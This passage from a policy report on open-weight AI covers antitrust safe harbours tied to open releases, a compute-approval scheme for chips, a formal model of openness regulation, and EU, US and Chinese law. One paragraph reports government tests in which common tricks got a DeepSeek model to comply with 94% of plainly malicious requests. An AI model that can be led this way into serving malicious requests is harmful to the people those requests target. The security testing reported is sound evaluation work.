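American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. An existing law on joint research gives companies that make such agreements only partial protection. Courts would have reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to delay dangerous models could also delay cheaper and better ones.

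An agreement among the leading American developers also wouldn't last long unless it included the open developers a few months behind them, most of which are Chinese. The American and Chinese governments would need a way to check each other's computing. In January 2025 Buterin suggested one as a last resort if defensive technology proved too slow. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approval would apply to all such chips or none, so no country could exempt its own. He imagined cutting the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

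Such a system would need most of the world's advanced chips to have the control built in, and nobody has built it at that scale. A state that secretly made its own chips would gain an enormous advantage while everyone else waited. The bodies granting approval would also hold great power, which is an odd result for someone who prefers decentralised defences.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

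Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, propose combining safety rules with support for open competition. Frontier labs would receive legal protection from antitrust claims when they cooperated on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In exchange, labs that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

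Labs have asked for this protection for years. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of cooperation on security. Legal uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

In return, the public would get American alternatives to Chinese open models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. Chinese models also tend to have more generous licences. Among models above 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese ones had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

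Gupta and his co-authors also cite CAISI's security tests from 2025. When testers used common tricks to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness itself doesn't explain DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking.

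A suitable release has to be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away a lab's valuable secrets. Gupta and his co-authors believe that such models exist but fall within a narrow range.

The window for releasing an older flagship model may be very narrow. Open models follow the frontier so closely that an American lab would have to publish its older flagship within about four months to compete. But the best head start for defenders in *The Oracle's Gambit* was five and a half months. If both figures are right, no release date would keep the lab competitive and also give defenders that head start.

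A lab could instead publish a new model that was strong at office work and weak at hacking. But that model would be a poor programming assistant, and programming is one of the most popular uses of AI.

A lab that would rather keep its models closed benefits if they fail the risk evaluation, because it then doesn't have to publish them. Unless it also loses the safe harbour when a model fails, it could cooperate with its rivals indefinitely without releasing anything. A lab could also meet the schedule by publishing a weak model. The rule would therefore need to define "capable", for example by setting a maximum lag on an independent index, and set a deadline for producing a safer version of any model that failed.

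The obvious penalty, losing the safe harbour, would matter only to labs that value the protection. For example, a lab that expects to lose 80 in sales by publishing and gain 50 from cooperation will choose not to publish. The companies with the best closed models have the most sales to lose by publishing.

Any safe harbour also has to exclude agreements on prices and customers. Companies that meet to discuss distillation could otherwise agree to cut off a competing start-up, which would harm the competition that the open releases were meant to support.

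*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a less demanding rule, which would make labs publish small versions of their large closed models so that outsiders can study how they work and test safety methods. It argues that methods developed on small models carry over well to large ones. A small model would be safer to publish than a flagship, but it would do little for competition because few customers would choose it over Kimi K3.

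### How a legal threshold changes what developers release

Governments can also encourage open release by exempting open models from other rules. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a developer responds when the law exempts models above a certain level of openness.

Their developer offers a model of quality α₀ and chooses its openness, ω, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A specialist company then adapts the model, raising its quality to α₁, and the two share the revenue. Adaptation is cheaper when the model is more open. The developer's payoff is:

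[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

Here δ is the developer's agreed share of the revenue from a closed model, and ε is the reputational benefit of openness. Preparing an open release costs α₀ω, and c sets the cost of running the model for customers. The last term, p, is the cost of regulation, which the developer avoids if ω reaches the legal threshold.

The table applies these equations to a weak model (α₀ = 0.1) and a strong one (α₀ = 1), with ε at 0.1 and c at 0.01. The two companies choose the revenue share that maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard assumption about bargaining.

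| Model | Threshold | Cost of regulation (p) | Developer's choice | Final quality | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 0 | Closed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.03 | Half open | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Strong | None | 0 | Closed | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.03 | Closed, pays p | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.90 | Half open | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
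| Strong | 0.8 | 1.50 | Withdraws | – | 0 | 0 |

With the weak model, the rule benefits both companies. The specialist would give the developer a larger share in return for more openness, but without the rule the developer would earn more by taking the larger share and keeping the model closed. The cost of regulation makes the developer's promise to open the model believable.

The same rule fails with the strong model. The developer would lose too much revenue by opening the model, so it pays the cost and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies slightly worse off. If the cost is 30 times as high, the developer makes the model half open, but the companies' combined payoff falls from about 1 to 0.64. With a stricter threshold and an even higher cost, the developer leaves the market.

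An exemption is therefore most likely to lead developers to open models that would earn little if kept closed. Qiu and colleagues point to a similar pattern in the real market, where companies such as Google publish weaker models and keep stronger ones closed. Their analysis leaves out competing developers and harm to outsiders, so a government can't use it to decide whether strong models should be open. Someone who fears open release at the frontier might see the small effect of exemptions there as an advantage.

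### The law in Europe

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, includes this kind of exemption. Article 53 exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

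Open developers who qualify for the exemption must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models from the exemption if their licences require some commercial users to make a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence has such a requirement, so K3 probably doesn't qualify, even though anyone can download its weights.

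The documentation exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is 63% of the threshold.

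The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European business.

### The law in the United States

Congress hasn't passed a general law requiring developers to have frontier models tested before release. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. It would also override state laws on how companies build AI. Lau and colleagues report that one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November to override only weaker state laws.

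Some states already have rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It covers open and closed models, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Federal testing remains formally voluntary. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the White House issued an executive order in early June 2026 asking for early access to models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners later that month at the government's request. Tech Policy Press calls the arrangement "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse might face export controls. It also calls for the arrangement to include open models.

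CAISI tests Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. But without the developer's cooperation, it can test a model only after release, when a bad result is useful for little more than warning users.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Congress advanced the bill in September, but this step did not make it law. The bill would require regular public warnings about models from foreign adversaries. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called this a double standard in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. A warning leaves companies free to choose, so it restricts competition much less than a ban.

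The House committees' November report goes further. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, it proposes banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. An order made public in October already bans DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The new proposals would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models.

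The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to remove. They admit that models are harder to trace, because a developer can adapt and rename one before putting it in another product. A contractor might break the ban without knowing it. Brookings warns that bans reduce innovation and provoke retaliation, and compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for American buyers while Chinese manufacturers expanded elsewhere.

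The recommendations aren't binding, and the two chairmen who issued them are Republicans. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control of the committees in January 2027.

### China's position

China supports open models to gain influence abroad but keeps the power to restrict them. The House committees report that China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow national rules on content and security.

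The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would apply to models based on their training computation, size and ranking. None of these criteria measures danger directly, so a small model that is unusually good at hacking could be exempt, while a large, harmless one could need a licence.
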